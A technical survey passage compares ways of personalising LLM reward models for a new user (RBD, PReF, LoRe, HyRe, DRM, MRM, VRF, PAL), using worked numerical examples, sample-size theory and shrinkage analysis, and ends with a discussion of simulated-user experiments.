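Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), from Eldagla and colleagues, avoids this with its split into a shared part, c̄, and a personal deviation, δ. For a new user, V and c̄ stay fixed, and RBD fits only δ by minimising, up to a choice of scale,

−Σ log σ((c̄ + δ) · pᵢ) + λ‖Vδ‖².

Suppose people on average like formality and are indifferent to brevity, so that c̄ = (1, 0), and the two directions are at right angles and have length 1. RBD's penalty with λ = 1/2 is then as strong as PReF's with β = 1, and it gives the (1.39, −0.75) in the table. Too strong a penalty pulls RBD's coefficients toward the average user's and PReF's toward zero, which would mean the user has no preferences. Making both penalties ten times stronger, for example, gives (1.06, −0.11) for RBD and (0.12, −0.12) for PReF.

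RBD also applies its penalty to Vδ, the change in the user's reward direction, rather than to δ itself. If a developer halves the length of v₁ and doubles every user's c₁, the rewards stay the same, but PReF's penalty on c₁ quadruples while RBD's penalty doesn't change.

The population average is a good default if most people are close to it, but a user with very unusual tastes needs extra comparisons to overcome the pull towards it. If people hardly differ in ways that the basis can represent, fitting δ only adds noise, which is roughly what Eldagla and colleagues found with recorded human choices.

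### Weights that cannot be negative

Bose and colleagues use the same logistic loss in LoRe, but they require every coefficient to be at least zero and the K coefficients to sum to one. With two directions, c must have the form (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1. The five gaps are then

1.5a − 0.5, 1.5a − 1, 0.5 + 0.5a, 0.5a − 1 and a − 0.5.

All of them increase with a, so the best choice is a = 1. LoRe therefore models the user as caring only about formality and gets the fourth comparison wrong. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because no allowed c gives brevity a negative coefficient. If the basis also contained the two opposite directions, informality and length, the fit would be equivalent to (0.5, −0.5), and all five predictions would be right.

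Forbidding negative weights keeps the predicted gap a weighted average of the gaps on the K directions, so the coefficients can't grow without limit and there is no penalty strength to choose. It also limits the damage from a few careless clicks, because if every basis direction is a plausible taste, any weighted average of them is probably plausible too. With signed coefficients and a single direction, an estimate slightly below zero reverses every decision. Lee and colleagues defend a similar restriction in HyRe as a trade between bias and variance. It excludes some users' true preferences, but the estimate depends less on which few comparisons the user supplied.

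Requiring non-negative weights limits the preferences that a given basis can represent. K signed coefficients can produce every direction in the K-dimensional subspace that the basis spans. Non-negative weights need at least K + 1 basis directions to do the same; for example, three directions 120 degrees apart can cover a plane. The difference is largest when K is small. With K = 1, LoRe's only coefficient must equal 1, so every user gets the same reward. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulated population, where users often disagreed outright, LoRe with K = 1 did no better than chance.

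The restriction does very little harm if everyone likes accuracy and clarity but in different proportions, and more if half the users like jokes and the other half can't stand them.

### Scoring each direction separately

HyRe and DRM score each head or direction by itself, and set

c_k = exp(−L_k) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where L_k is the loss of head k on the adaptation set.

Lee and colleagues explain the formula as a form of Bayesian updating. Each head is a hypothesis about the user, and all K hypotheses start equally probable. If L_k is the sum of −log σ over the comparisons, then exp(−L_k) is the probability that head k assigns to all the user's choices together, and the formula is exactly Bayes' rule. With other losses, the formula is a form of generalised Bayesian inference.

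For classification tasks, Lee and colleagues prefer counting mistakes to using the logarithmic loss, which they found gave worse results. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one odd comparison can nearly eliminate a good head. If a head scores the rejected answer 10 points above the chosen one, the logarithmic loss multiplies the head's weight by about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, while counting mistakes multiplies it by e⁻¹, or 0.37.

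The hypotheses in this calculation are that the user matches head 1, or head 2, and so on. There is no hypothesis that the user is a mixture. With little data the weights are spread over many heads, which looks like a mixture, but as comparisons accumulate the weight moves to whichever head predicts best. (Heads that predict equally well share it.)

For DRM, Luo and colleagues define the loss as an average over the adaptation set, whereas HyRe uses a sum. Suppose two heads have average losses of 0.5 and 0.6. Under DRM's formula, the better head gets 1.1 times the weight of the other, however many comparisons there are. Under HyRe's, it gets 1.6 times the weight after five comparisons and 148 times after fifty. DRM's weights therefore never concentrate on a single direction, and if they are read as Bayesian, any amount of data counts as a single comparison.

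### What DRM's rule amounts to

DRM's basis contains both v and −v for each principal component, so the coefficient that matters is the difference between their two weights. It has a simple form, thanks to the identity

log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t.

Apply this to each comparison, with t as the projection on v, and take the average. The left-hand side becomes the loss of −v minus the loss of v, and the right-hand side becomes m, the user's mean projection on v. Therefore

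weight of v / weight of −v = exp(m).

If s is the sum of the two weights, the net coefficient on v is s · tanh(m/2), which is close to s · m/2 when m is small.

In the example, the mean projection is 0.5 on formality and −0.5 on brevity. Each pair of opposite directions has half the total weight, so the net coefficients are 0.5 × tanh(0.25) = 0.12 for formality and −0.12 for brevity. HyRe's summed loss replaces the mean projection of 0.5 with a sum of 2.5, which gives 0.5 × tanh(1.25) = 0.42 and −0.42. Counting mistakes instead of summing the loss would give 0.45 and −0.45.

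If s is about the same for every pair, DRM's final reward direction is roughly proportional to Σ m_k v_k, summed over the 50 components. This is the part of the user's average embedding difference that lies in the basis. DRM therefore comes close to averaging the embeddings of the answers the user chose, averaging those they rejected, and using the difference as the reward direction. PCA discards the mean difference when it builds the basis, and this step adds a mean back, calculated from one user's comparisons. PReF with a heavy penalty does nearly the same thing, which is why the two rows of the table with 0.12 look the same.

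A difference of means ignores correlations between directions. Suppose a user cares only about formality, but the more formal answers they saw were usually longer. The mean projection on length is also positive, so DRM gives length a coefficient too, and more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. With enough comparisons, logistic regression would give length a coefficient near zero, because length doesn't help predict the user's choices once formality is taken into account. Five comparisons are too few for either method to separate the two, so DRM is only slightly worse than logistic regression at first and falls further behind as the adaptation set grows.

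DRM has some protection here, because principal components are uncorrelated over the pooled data. They may still be correlated over one user's comparisons, by chance or because of the prompts the user chose. HyRe has less protection. If 60 of its 100 heads are nearly identical, the prediction they share starts with 60% of the weight.

Luo and colleagues also normalise the features on the adaptation set, so that comparisons with very large values don't dominate the loss. They don't give the formula, but it can't subtract the mean embedding difference, because m would then be zero for every direction and each v would cancel exactly with its −v. Dividing each projection by its spread would be harmless in principle, and m would then measure how consistently a direction favours the chosen answers. But a spread estimated from three comparisons is very unreliable, which may partly explain why DRM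 was unstable with so few.

### A learned starting point

MRM uses the same weighted sum of K base functions and the same logistic loss, but Cai and colleagues don't minimise the loss for a new user. They start from shared coefficients c₀ and take one or a few gradient steps:

c = c₀ − α∇L(c₀),

where L is the loss on the user's comparisons and α is the step size. Taking so few steps has much the same effect as a penalty, because c can't move far from c₀.

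The method is distinctive in how they choose c₀. In training, they split each rater's comparisons into a 10% set and a 90% set. Starting from c₀, they adjust the rater's coefficients with one gradient step on the smaller set, then measure the loss of the adjusted coefficients on the larger set. They update c₀ and the base functions to reduce that second loss. This is meta-learning, meaning that training improves the result after adaptation. c₀ is therefore trained to give a low loss after one step, whereas RBD's c̄ suits the training raters as a group.

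In the example, a step of size 0.5 from (1, 0) gives (1.30, −0.59), which narrowly gets the fourth comparison wrong. A step of size 1 gives (1.60, −1.19), which gets all five right.

The steps in the experiments appear to be much smaller. Cai and colleagues use two coefficients (K = 2) and one step of the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam rescales the gradient, so its first step moves each coefficient up or down by about the learning rate, however strong the evidence is. If the optimiser starts afresh for each user, both coefficients move up or down by about 0.001, and there are only four possible results. Such small changes could affect many predictions only if the base functions produced very large scores.

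When Cai and colleagues removed meta-learning, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%. Meta-learning trains the base functions as well as the starting point, so a better shared reward could explain the difference as easily as better adaptation to individuals.

To avoid neglecting people with unusual tastes, MRM also gives more weight in training to raters whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies a rater's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss in the current batch and γ is 0.5. A rater whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. However, raters who click at random also have high losses, so they get more weight too. When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold so that only the hardest tenth of raters to predict lay above it, accuracy fell overall and even among the hardest users, as one would expect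 if many of them were inconsistent rather than unusual.

### A distribution instead of a single estimate

All the rules so far produce a single c, with no indication of how sure the system should be about it. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents a user as a normal distribution in a learned space. It finds the coefficients in three steps:

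1. A small trained network, the encoder, turns each comparison into a normal distribution with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² in each dimension of the space.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together. The user's mean μ_u is then an average of the μᵢ in which each counts in proportion to 1/σᵢ², and the user's variance σ_u² is 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²). In one dimension, comparisons with means 1 and −1 and variances 1 and 4 combine into a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.8.
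3. Each of the K base functions has its own normal distribution in the same space, learned in training. A function's coefficient depends on how close its distribution is to the user's. The coefficients are proportional to exp(−distance/τ), where τ is a constant and the distance is (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²)/D in a space of D dimensions.

The coefficients are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe, so the same argument about opposite tastes applies. The difference is that the encoder is trained on many raters, so it can learn which kinds of choices usually go with which kinds of people instead of treating each new user as a separate regression problem.

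The user's variance depends only on the variances of the individual comparisons, and the encoder processes each comparison separately. Two comparisons that point in opposite directions therefore give the same σ_u as two that agree, if the encoder assigns them the same variances. The VRF paper gives an example of two users who each made ten comparisons, and attributes one user's higher uncertainty to more varied tastes. Since the formula doesn't compare the choices with one another, the difference must come from the encoder assigning higher variances to that user's individual comparisons.

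Uncertainty about the user also has a limited effect on the coefficients. If all K base functions have the same spread, the term ‖σ_u − σ_k‖² is the same for all of them and cancels out. If their spreads differ, the term moves a user the system knows little about towards the base functions with the widest distributions, which aren't necessarily the safest choice for that user.

A second kind of uncertainty appears in VRF's training loss. If the base functions disagree about a pair of answers, VRF makes a less confident prediction. It calculates the weighted mean M and the weighted variance S of their K gaps, and predicts a probability of

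σ( M / √(1 + πS/8) ).

With equal weights on two functions whose gaps are 3 and −1, M is 1 and S is 4. The ordinary formula gives 73%, and this one gives 65%. The denominator is always positive, so it can't change which answer wins. It does affect training, because pairs on which the user's base functions disagree have less influence.

VRF is also faster, because it needs no optimisation for a new user. After the main network has processed the answers, VRF sets the coefficients in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and another method based on gradient steps. For a million users, that would take about ten minutes instead of about 30 hours. A single user wouldn't notice a delay of a tenth of a second, and a solver designed for regressions with so few unknowns could probably remove much of the difference.

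### Choosing which questions to ask

Most of this work uses whatever comparisons the user happened to make. PReF can instead choose each question to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far. Shenfeld and colleagues adapted this way of choosing questions from research on logistic bandits, problems where a system learns from yes-or-no responses while choosing what to try next.

They keep track of a K × K matrix,

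H = Σ σ′(c · pᵢ) pᵢpᵢᵀ + βI,

where c is the current estimate and σ′ is the slope of σ. H records how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction. The slope is 0.25 when the model considers a question a toss-up and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure of the answer, so a question with a predictable answer adds almost nothing. For a possible new question with projections p, the uncertainty is

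√(p · H⁻¹p).

This is proportional to the largest error that the model could plausibly be making about that question.

Suppose the user in the example has answered only the first question, with projections (1, −0.5), and β = 1. Another question with the same projections has an uncertainty of 0.98. A question with projections (0.5, 1), a vector of the same length at right angles to the first, has an uncertainty of 1.12, so PReF would choose it. After all five comparisons, the uncertainty is almost equal in every direction, and there's little reason to prefer one question to another if their projection vectors have the same length.

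PReF can generate pairs of answers for the user to compare, so it doesn't need an existing set. It finds the direction of greatest uncertainty, ν, and has a language model write one answer with basis scores close to ν/2 and another with scores close to −ν/2. This works only as well as the language model can match those scores. The mathematical guarantee is also loose, because the region that should contain the user's true coefficients grows exponentially with K. That doesn't affect which question PReF chooses, since the same factor multiplies every candidate's uncertainty.

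In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. That is a large reduction for a person who has to answer them, but the users in the test were simulated by language models, which don't get tired or bored. The most informative pairs also tend to be extreme, and a real person may find both answers strange and choose less consistently. HyRe offers a more cautious option, picking questions from an existing pool according to how much the heads disagree about them.

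The user's answers affect PReF's choice of the next question only through the slope σ′, which stays near 0.25 while all the model's predictions are uncertain. So the first few questions are nearly the same for every user who gets the same prompts. A developer could write them in advance as a fixed questionnaire and check that the answer options read naturally, while losing very little.

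## What theory says about data size and differences between users

A new user's comparisons are useful only if they give better coefficients than the developer could have guessed without them. The natural guess is the population direction. Whether five or fifty comparisons can improve on that guess depends mostly on how much people differ, and a short calculation gives a rough answer.

### How precisely n comparisons determine a coefficient

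Suppose the K directions are uncorrelated over the comparisons a user sees, and each is scaled so that its projections have a root mean square of 1. With this scaling, if a user's coefficient on a direction is 1, an answer that scores 1 higher on that direction and the same on the others wins 73% of the time.

The information that one comparison carries about coefficient k is σ′(c · p) p_k², where σ′ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. If the user's choices are close to even, the slope is about 1/4. Since p_k² averages 1, each comparison carries information of about 1/4 and n comparisons carry n/4. The standard error of the coefficient is one over the square root of that, or

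2/√n.

The standard error of a user's estimated coefficient is 0.89 with five comparisons, 0.63 with ten and 0.28 with fifty. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the estimate has the wrong sign about 29% of the time with five comparisons and about 4% of the time with fifty.

The formula is optimistic when directions are correlated. If two directions have a correlation of 0.8, they are hard to tell apart, and the standard error of each coefficient is two-thirds larger than if they were uncorrelated. The formula also assumes that n is well above K. When n is below K, an unpenalised fit usually has no finite solution.

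Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how many comparisons are needed to estimate the direction of the whole vector c, assuming that the projections follow independent standard normal distributions. Let β be the length of c, so that a user with a large β chooses very consistently, and let ε be the acceptable distance between the estimated and true directions when both have length 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number needed is as follows.

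| Strength of preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Weak (β below about 1) | K/(β²ε²) |
| Moderate (β between 1 and 1/ε) | K/(βε²) |
| Nearly deterministic (β above 1/ε) | K/ε |

The result for weak preferences agrees with the 2/√n calculation. If each of the K coefficients has a squared error of 4/n, their total squared error is 4K/n, and dividing by β² converts this into an error in direction. A user whose preferences are half as strong therefore needs four times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Hsu and Mazumdar note that a simple linear estimator, essentially an average of the projections, achieves the best possible rate in this case. This is reassuring for DRM, whose rule is close to such an average, although real projections are correlated.

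### When a personal fit beats the population direction

Let τ be the standard deviation of users' true coefficients around the population value. Using the population value for everyone gives an average squared error of τ² per coefficient. An unpenalised personal fit gives 4/n. The personal fit therefore has the smaller error only if

n > 4/τ².

That is 4 comparisons if τ = 1, 16 if τ = 0.5 and 44 if τ = 0.3. K cancels out because both errors are summed over the same K coefficients.

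If people differ more on some directions than on others, the threshold depends on the average of τ² across directions. Suppose K = 8 and τ is 1 on two directions and 0 on the other six. The average of τ² is 0.25, so the threshold is 16 comparisons. It would be 4 if the developer had kept only the two directions on which people differ.

A similar threshold exists in federated learning, where many devices each hold a little data and train models together. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that either fitting one model to everybody or fitting each user separately is always as good as any other strategy in the worst case, up to a constant factor. One shared model is best when the squared differences between users are below roughly one over the number of examples per user, and separate models are best above that. The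 theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which unpenalised logistic regression doesn't have when n is below K. A developer can apply the rule without knowing τ by trying both strategies on the training raters and seeing which predicts better.

### What shrinkage adds

The developer can also move the personal estimate part of the way back to the population value. The best fraction of the personal deviation to keep is

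s = τ² / (τ² + 4/n),

and the remaining squared error is (1 − s)τ². So s is also the share of the population direction's error that the user's comparisons remove.

| τ | Threshold 4/τ² | s at n = 5 | s at n = 10 | s at n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

With the right s, the threshold disappears, since even one comparison helps a little on average. The penalty in RBD has this effect if its strength matches τ. But shrinkage can't make up for a lack of data. At the old threshold it halves the error of either simple strategy, and everywhere else it improves on the better of the two by less than that.

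The developer also has to know τ fairly well. Keeping more than twice the best fraction is worse than ignoring the user's comparisons. With five comparisons and τ = 0.3, the best fraction is 0.10, but a developer who believed τ was 0.5 would keep 0.24 and do slightly worse than the population direction. Too little shrinkage is a plausible reason why the personal fits of Eldagla and colleagues with five comparisons did worse than the population direction.

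Suppose that K = 8, the population coefficients are 1 on one direction and 0 on the rest, and the projections are normally distributed. With τ = 0.3 on every direction, the population direction predicts about 65% of a typical user's held-out choices. The user's exact coefficients would predict only about 71%, because the choices are noisy. A properly shrunken fit predicts about 66% with ten comparisons and 68% with fifty. With τ = 1, the population direction predicts about 59%, a fit to ten comparisons roughly 70%, and the exact coefficients about 84%. Ten comparisons therefore improve accuracy by about one point in the first population and eleven in the second. A researcher would need thousands of held-out comparisons to detect the one-point gain reliably.

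### Many raters or many comparisons from each

So far the population value has been taken as known, but the developer has to estimate it from the m training raters. If each of them makes N comparisons, the average of their fitted coefficients has a squared error of about

(τ² + 4/N) / m.

Adding raters reduces both parts of the error, but adding comparisons per rater reduces only the 4/N part. If the number of raters, m, stays the same, the error can't fall below τ²/m, because those raters may happen to have unusual tastes.

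Barreto and colleagues prove a much more general result of the same form, which holds for any reward model, linear or not. Take one fixed model. Let L_S be its average loss on the training comparisons and L_D its average loss on new comparisons from the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/N + B) ) ].

- **W** is the variance of the loss within a rater's own comparisons, averaged over raters. It reflects noise and the differing difficulty of the comparisons, and dividing by N reduces it.
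- **B** is the variance between raters in their average loss. No number of comparisons per rater reduces it.
- **g** is ln(2/δ), the price of confidence. For 95% confidence it is about 3.7.

When m is large, the right-hand side is roughly √(2g(W/N + B)/m), so four times as many raters halve it.

The proof treats each rater's average loss as one random draw. Raters are independent of each other, even though comparisons from the same rater aren't, so Bernstein's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent quantities, applies to the m averages. Each average has variance W/N + B. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, as the inequality requires.

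As an illustration, take W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons.

| Raters (m) | Comparisons each (N) | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Giving the 100 raters unlimited comparisons would only lower their bound from 0.043 to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one comparison from each rater, though they accept this may not be feasible.

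This advice works for estimating an average loss, but learning how people differ takes several judgements from each person. To estimate τ², the developer subtracts the variance due to noise, which is 4/N for N comparisons per rater, from the variance of the raters' fitted coefficients. If the coefficients are normally distributed, the error of that estimate for a fixed total number of comparisons is smallest when N = 4/τ², which is also the threshold for a new user. For example, if τ = 0.5, the best number is 16 comparisons per rater. A dataset for personalisation should therefore have many raters and a fair number of comparisons from each.

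B also differs from τ², because it measures how unequally a model serves people, which may have little to do with how much their tastes differ. In the example of the 51 to 49 vote, the shared model scores the two answers almost equally, so its loss is nearly the same for both camps and B is close to zero, even though the camps have opposite tastes. The bound for the shared model is then small, but it only guarantees that the model will be about as bad on new users as it was on the training raters.

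### When users agree

If τ = 0, the best fraction to keep is zero, and an unpenalised fit adds a squared error of 4/n per coefficient without any benefit.

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing a class of shared models with a larger class that also includes models that can distinguish between users. If everyone has the same preferences, the best model in the larger class is a shared one, so the larger class can't lower the achievable loss. But with more candidates, training is more likely to select one that fits the sample by luck. In their bound for the selected model, g includes the logarithm of the size of the class, so the larger class may need more data to reach the same loss. If users disagree, the larger class can contain a much better model, which may well be worth the extra data.

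A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error rises, although the 4/n calculation shows that it does in the linear case. The general form of the bound for the selected model also gives no useful numerical value, because the exponent in its estimate of the class size includes the number of users multiplied by the number of possible prompts and pairs of answers. For text, this product is enormous.

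### How many directions a user's data can support

Using the population value for a direction, instead of fitting it to the user, adds τ² to the error. Fitting it without a penalty adds 4/n, so doing so is worthwhile only if that direction's τ² exceeds 4/n.

Suppose the directions are ordered by how much people differ on them, with τ² equal to 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. One direction passes the test with five comparisons, two pass with ten, and four pass with fifty. The best K therefore depends on how much data each user will supply. Shrinking each direction's coefficient according to its own τ removes most of the harm from extra directions, but the developer must then estimate each τ from the training raters.

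The coefficient errors also add up when the model compares two answers. For an unpenalised fit, the typical error in the predicted reward gap is √(K × 4/n) = 2√(K/n). With K = 8 coefficients and n = 10 comparisons, the error is 1.8, enough to turn a 73% preference for one answer into a 69% preference for the other.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, prove that the data a user must supply grows with K and not with the size of the embedding. Their method gives each user an ideal point in embedding space and scores an answer by how close it is to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K learned prototypes, with the weights restricted as in LoRe. If the embedding has d dimensions and each person makes n comparisons, the expected loss for new users exceeds that of the best possible prototypes by at most about

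√((d² + dK²)/m) + √(K/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The part with m is the cost of learning the shared model, and it falls only with more raters. The part with n is the cost of placing the new user among the prototypes. For people in the training data, Chen and colleagues show that about K comparisons each are enough, whereas an earlier analysis without prototypes required about d.

However, with 4,096 dimensions, the number of raters m has to be around 17 million before the shared part is small. The d² arises because PAL learns a full d × d matrix to define distance. A basis of K linear directions has only dK numbers to learn, so it would presumably need far fewer raters. In the full theorem, the new user's part is 3√(K/n) for a loss with a maximum slope of 1. With K = 8, this exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, until n reaches 72. The theorem also assumes a linear model and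 answers whose embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere. It supports the claim that fewer unknowns need fewer comparisons, but a developer can't use it to decide whether ten comparisons are enough.

PReF's theory has a similar weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues use a confidence set, which is a region around the estimate ĉ that should contain the user's true coefficients c:

√( (c − ĉ) · H(c)(c − ĉ) ) ≤ γ, where γ grows like K log(n/δ).

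H is the matrix that PReF uses to choose its questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the statement holds after every question, even though the system chooses later questions based on earlier answers. An ordinary standard error doesn't account for this dependence. But γ grows in proportion to K, while the radius of an ordinary confidence region grows like √K. The result assumes that the user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the learned functions, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the projections of any comparison have a total length of at most 1.

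The radius grows exponentially with K because Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate H at ĉ to make the set easy to compute. This multiplies the radius by a factor of order e^K, or about 400 for the six functions they used for PRISM. They suspect that a better analysis would give a tighter bound, since the method works well in practice. The current theory can't be used to decide when to stop asking a user questions.

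A stopping rule also depends on how close the candidate answers are in reward. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) bounds the number of questions a system has to ask one user about a set of candidates. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and inversely with the square of the reward gap between candidates. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the bound, until the gap reaches a chosen tolerance, but a mistake between two nearly equal answers also matters less to the user.

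### Tastes outside the basis

All these results assume that the basis can represent the user's taste. The cost can be large when it can't.

Suppose a user has a coefficient of 1 for formality and 1 for humour, and the basis includes formality but nothing related to humour. Under the same assumptions as before, the user's true reward predicts about 72% of their choices. The best reward in the span of the basis predicts about 65%, however many comparisons the user supplies, because the regression treats the influence of humour as random noise.

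A missing direction is harder to notice when qualities are correlated. If funny answers also tend to be informal, and the basis has a direction for informality but none for humour, the regression will use informality as a stand-in for humour. Held-out accuracy improves because the held-out comparisons have the same correlation. But when the system uses the reward to choose among new answers, it may pick informal ones that aren't funny.

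Non-negative weights tighten this limit, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL doesn't generalise to new users who fall outside the region between its prototypes.

The range of preferences the basis can represent depends on the training raters. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), learning the basis efficiently requires that the users' coefficient vectors together span every reward direction that can change which answer is best. If they do, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model has bounded total regret (the reward users lose by not getting their best answer), however long it runs. Otherwise, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

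The condition holds if the average of ccᵀ over users is invertible, which requires at least K users with linearly independent coefficient vectors. These users can agree about what is good. For K = 2, one user with coefficients of 1.5 for formality and 0.5 for brevity and another with the two swapped are enough. But if none of the users cares about humour, adding more users like them won't reveal a humour direction.

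Kang's theorems cover a fixed set of users who keep giving feedback, and they assume that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. The main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. The condition is therefore more useful for deciding which raters to recruit than for predicting how well the model will serve a new user with ten comparisons.

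## Experiments with simulated users

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what each user likes and can check the fitted coefficients against a known answer. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of comparisons or how much users disagree, which is rarely possible with real people. Simulations are therefore the most direct test of the theory, but they can't measure how much real people differ.

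### More comparisons from each new user

Barreto and colleagues defined their simulated users by 13 properties of a text that a program can calculate. Some are superficial, such as an answer's length or its share of vowels. Others depend on grammar, such as the share of adjectives, and a few on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each property, with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and always chooses the answer with the higher weighted sum. The prompts and answers come from UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, but the simulated choices replace the original ones.

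The standard version has 60 training raters, and a user likes each property with probability p = 0.7. The network learns its features from the raters' choices and is not given the 13 properties. A shared reward model trained on the same choices predicted 62.6% of 500 new users' choices. The table shows the personal fit's results with K = 32.

| Comparisons (n) | Measured accuracy | Calculated accuracy with a perfect basis |
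|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 57% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 62% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 65% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 70% |
| 30 | 76.6% | 78% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 82% |
| 90 | 79.0% | 86% |

The last column is a rough calculation for comparison. It assumes that the basis measures all 13 properties exactly, that their projections are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and that the estimated direction is just the average of the user's projections. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

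a / √(a² + (13 − a²)/n), where a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

and the accuracy is 1 − arccos(cosine)/π. Under the same assumptions, the population direction should predict about 64% of choices, close to the 62.6% that the shared model achieved.

With five comparisons or fewer, the personal fit did worse than the shared model. The theory predicts such a threshold for a fit that ignores the population. By the same calculation, a fit shrunk toward the average user's coefficients by the right amount would reach about 69% with five comparisons, 10 points above the measured figure.

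The jump of almost 12 points between five and ten comparisons is odd. Barreto and colleagues attribute the poor results with very few comparisons to the many combinations of 13 tastes that could explain the same choices, but that should produce a gradual rise like the one in the last column. The optimiser may be partly responsible, because they tested the three smallest sizes as an extension of the main experiment, and an unpenalised fit depends on when the optimiser stops.

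With more than 30 comparisons, the measured accuracy levels off while the calculated accuracy keeps rising. The simulated users never make mistakes, so the most likely reason is that the learned features only approximate the 13 properties. The properties that depend on meaning are probably the hardest for the network to learn.

Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user fewer preferences, and PReF needed fewer comparisons. Their Attributes dataset has seven qualities, each with two opposite poles, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. Each user prefers one pole from each of two qualities, which gives 84 possible users. GPT-4o simulated them all, with instructions to prefer, for example, formal and humorous answers. Every user judged the same 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders in case it favoured the first answer.

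PReF scored 77% with 5 comparisons from a new user, 83% with 10 and 85% with 20. The paper's text describes these figures as AUC-ROC but the caption labels them win rates, so they can't safely be compared with the accuracies above. AUC-ROC measures how well the model separates the two possible choices, and chance is also 50%. The learning curves, which are clearer, show that with fewer than ten comparisons PReF's AUC-ROC was 10 to 15% higher than that of a single shared reward model, and that five comparisons were enough to beat it.

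Two tastes are easier to find than 13, and PReF's penalty probably helped too. New users also gave their comparisons on prompts that had been used to train the basis, which probably made their projections more accurate than they would be on new text. The final test covered only about 17 users and 20 pairs of answers.

The reported gap puts the shared model well above chance. This is surprising because each taste has as many opponents as supporters among the 84 users, so a single reward should be close to chance. GPT-4o probably still picks the better answer some of the time, even when it is playing a user who likes rudeness.

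### More training raters

Barreto and colleagues found that the advantage over a shared model grew when they increased the number of training raters from 20 to 100. They also lengthened the training so that each rater still supplied about the same number of comparisons, which raised the total amount of data fivefold. The experiment therefore doesn't test their advice to spread a fixed budget over as many raters as possible.

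With more raters, the model predicted the raters' own choices less accurately but became more useful for new users. This would be expected if a model with 32 features partly memorises the raters when there are only 20 of them.

Kang's proven condition for learning a basis, that the average of ccᵀ is invertible, suggests another reason. The smallest eigenvalue of that average measures how much information the raters provide about the combination of tastes they cover least. With 13 properties, 20 random raters will almost always satisfy the condition, but only narrowly. With 100 raters, the smallest eigenvalue would be about eight times larger, according to a rough estimate from random-matrix theory.

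The standard training run also used about 192,000 judgements, or 3,200 per simulated rater, which is far more than most people would agree to make. LoRe's simulation with the PersonalLLM dataset, in which 1,000 raters made 45 comparisons each, is a more realistic model of how a company might collect such data.

### More disagreement between users

In the 13-property experiment, the variance of each coefficient between users is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.84 at the standard value of 0.7, and 0.23 at p = 0.94, when nearly all users like each property. Barreto and colleagues found that personal coefficients helped more when users disagreed more, as the theory predicts.

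They also tested raters who aren't typical of the users, keeping p at 0.65 for the new users and varying it for the raters. The mismatch harmed both models, but it harmed the shared one much more, especially as the raters' p approached 0.5. At p = 0.5 the raters' tastes cancel out, so a shared model has nothing to learn, even though a suitable population direction could predict about 60% of the new users' choices. The adaptive model needs the raters to differ from one another in the same respects as the new users do, but it doesn't need them to agree with the new users on average.

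In an earlier version of the paper, the simulated users weighed four qualities scored by GPT-4: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In one condition, each of 120 raters cared mostly about a single quality. These qualities usually go together, so four raters who each cared only about a different one would all agree on 54% of the pairs, and at least three would agree on 85%. Adaptation brought little benefit to two of the three new users, because the majority view already matched their choices about 70% of the time.

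Barreto and colleagues then replaced the raters with 120 others but kept the new users the same. For every group of raters that liked one quality and disliked another, there was now a group with the opposite preferences. The shared model's performance fell to chance, while the adaptive model did about as well as before. Much of the apparent gain from personalisation in the second condition therefore comes from the shared model getting worse.

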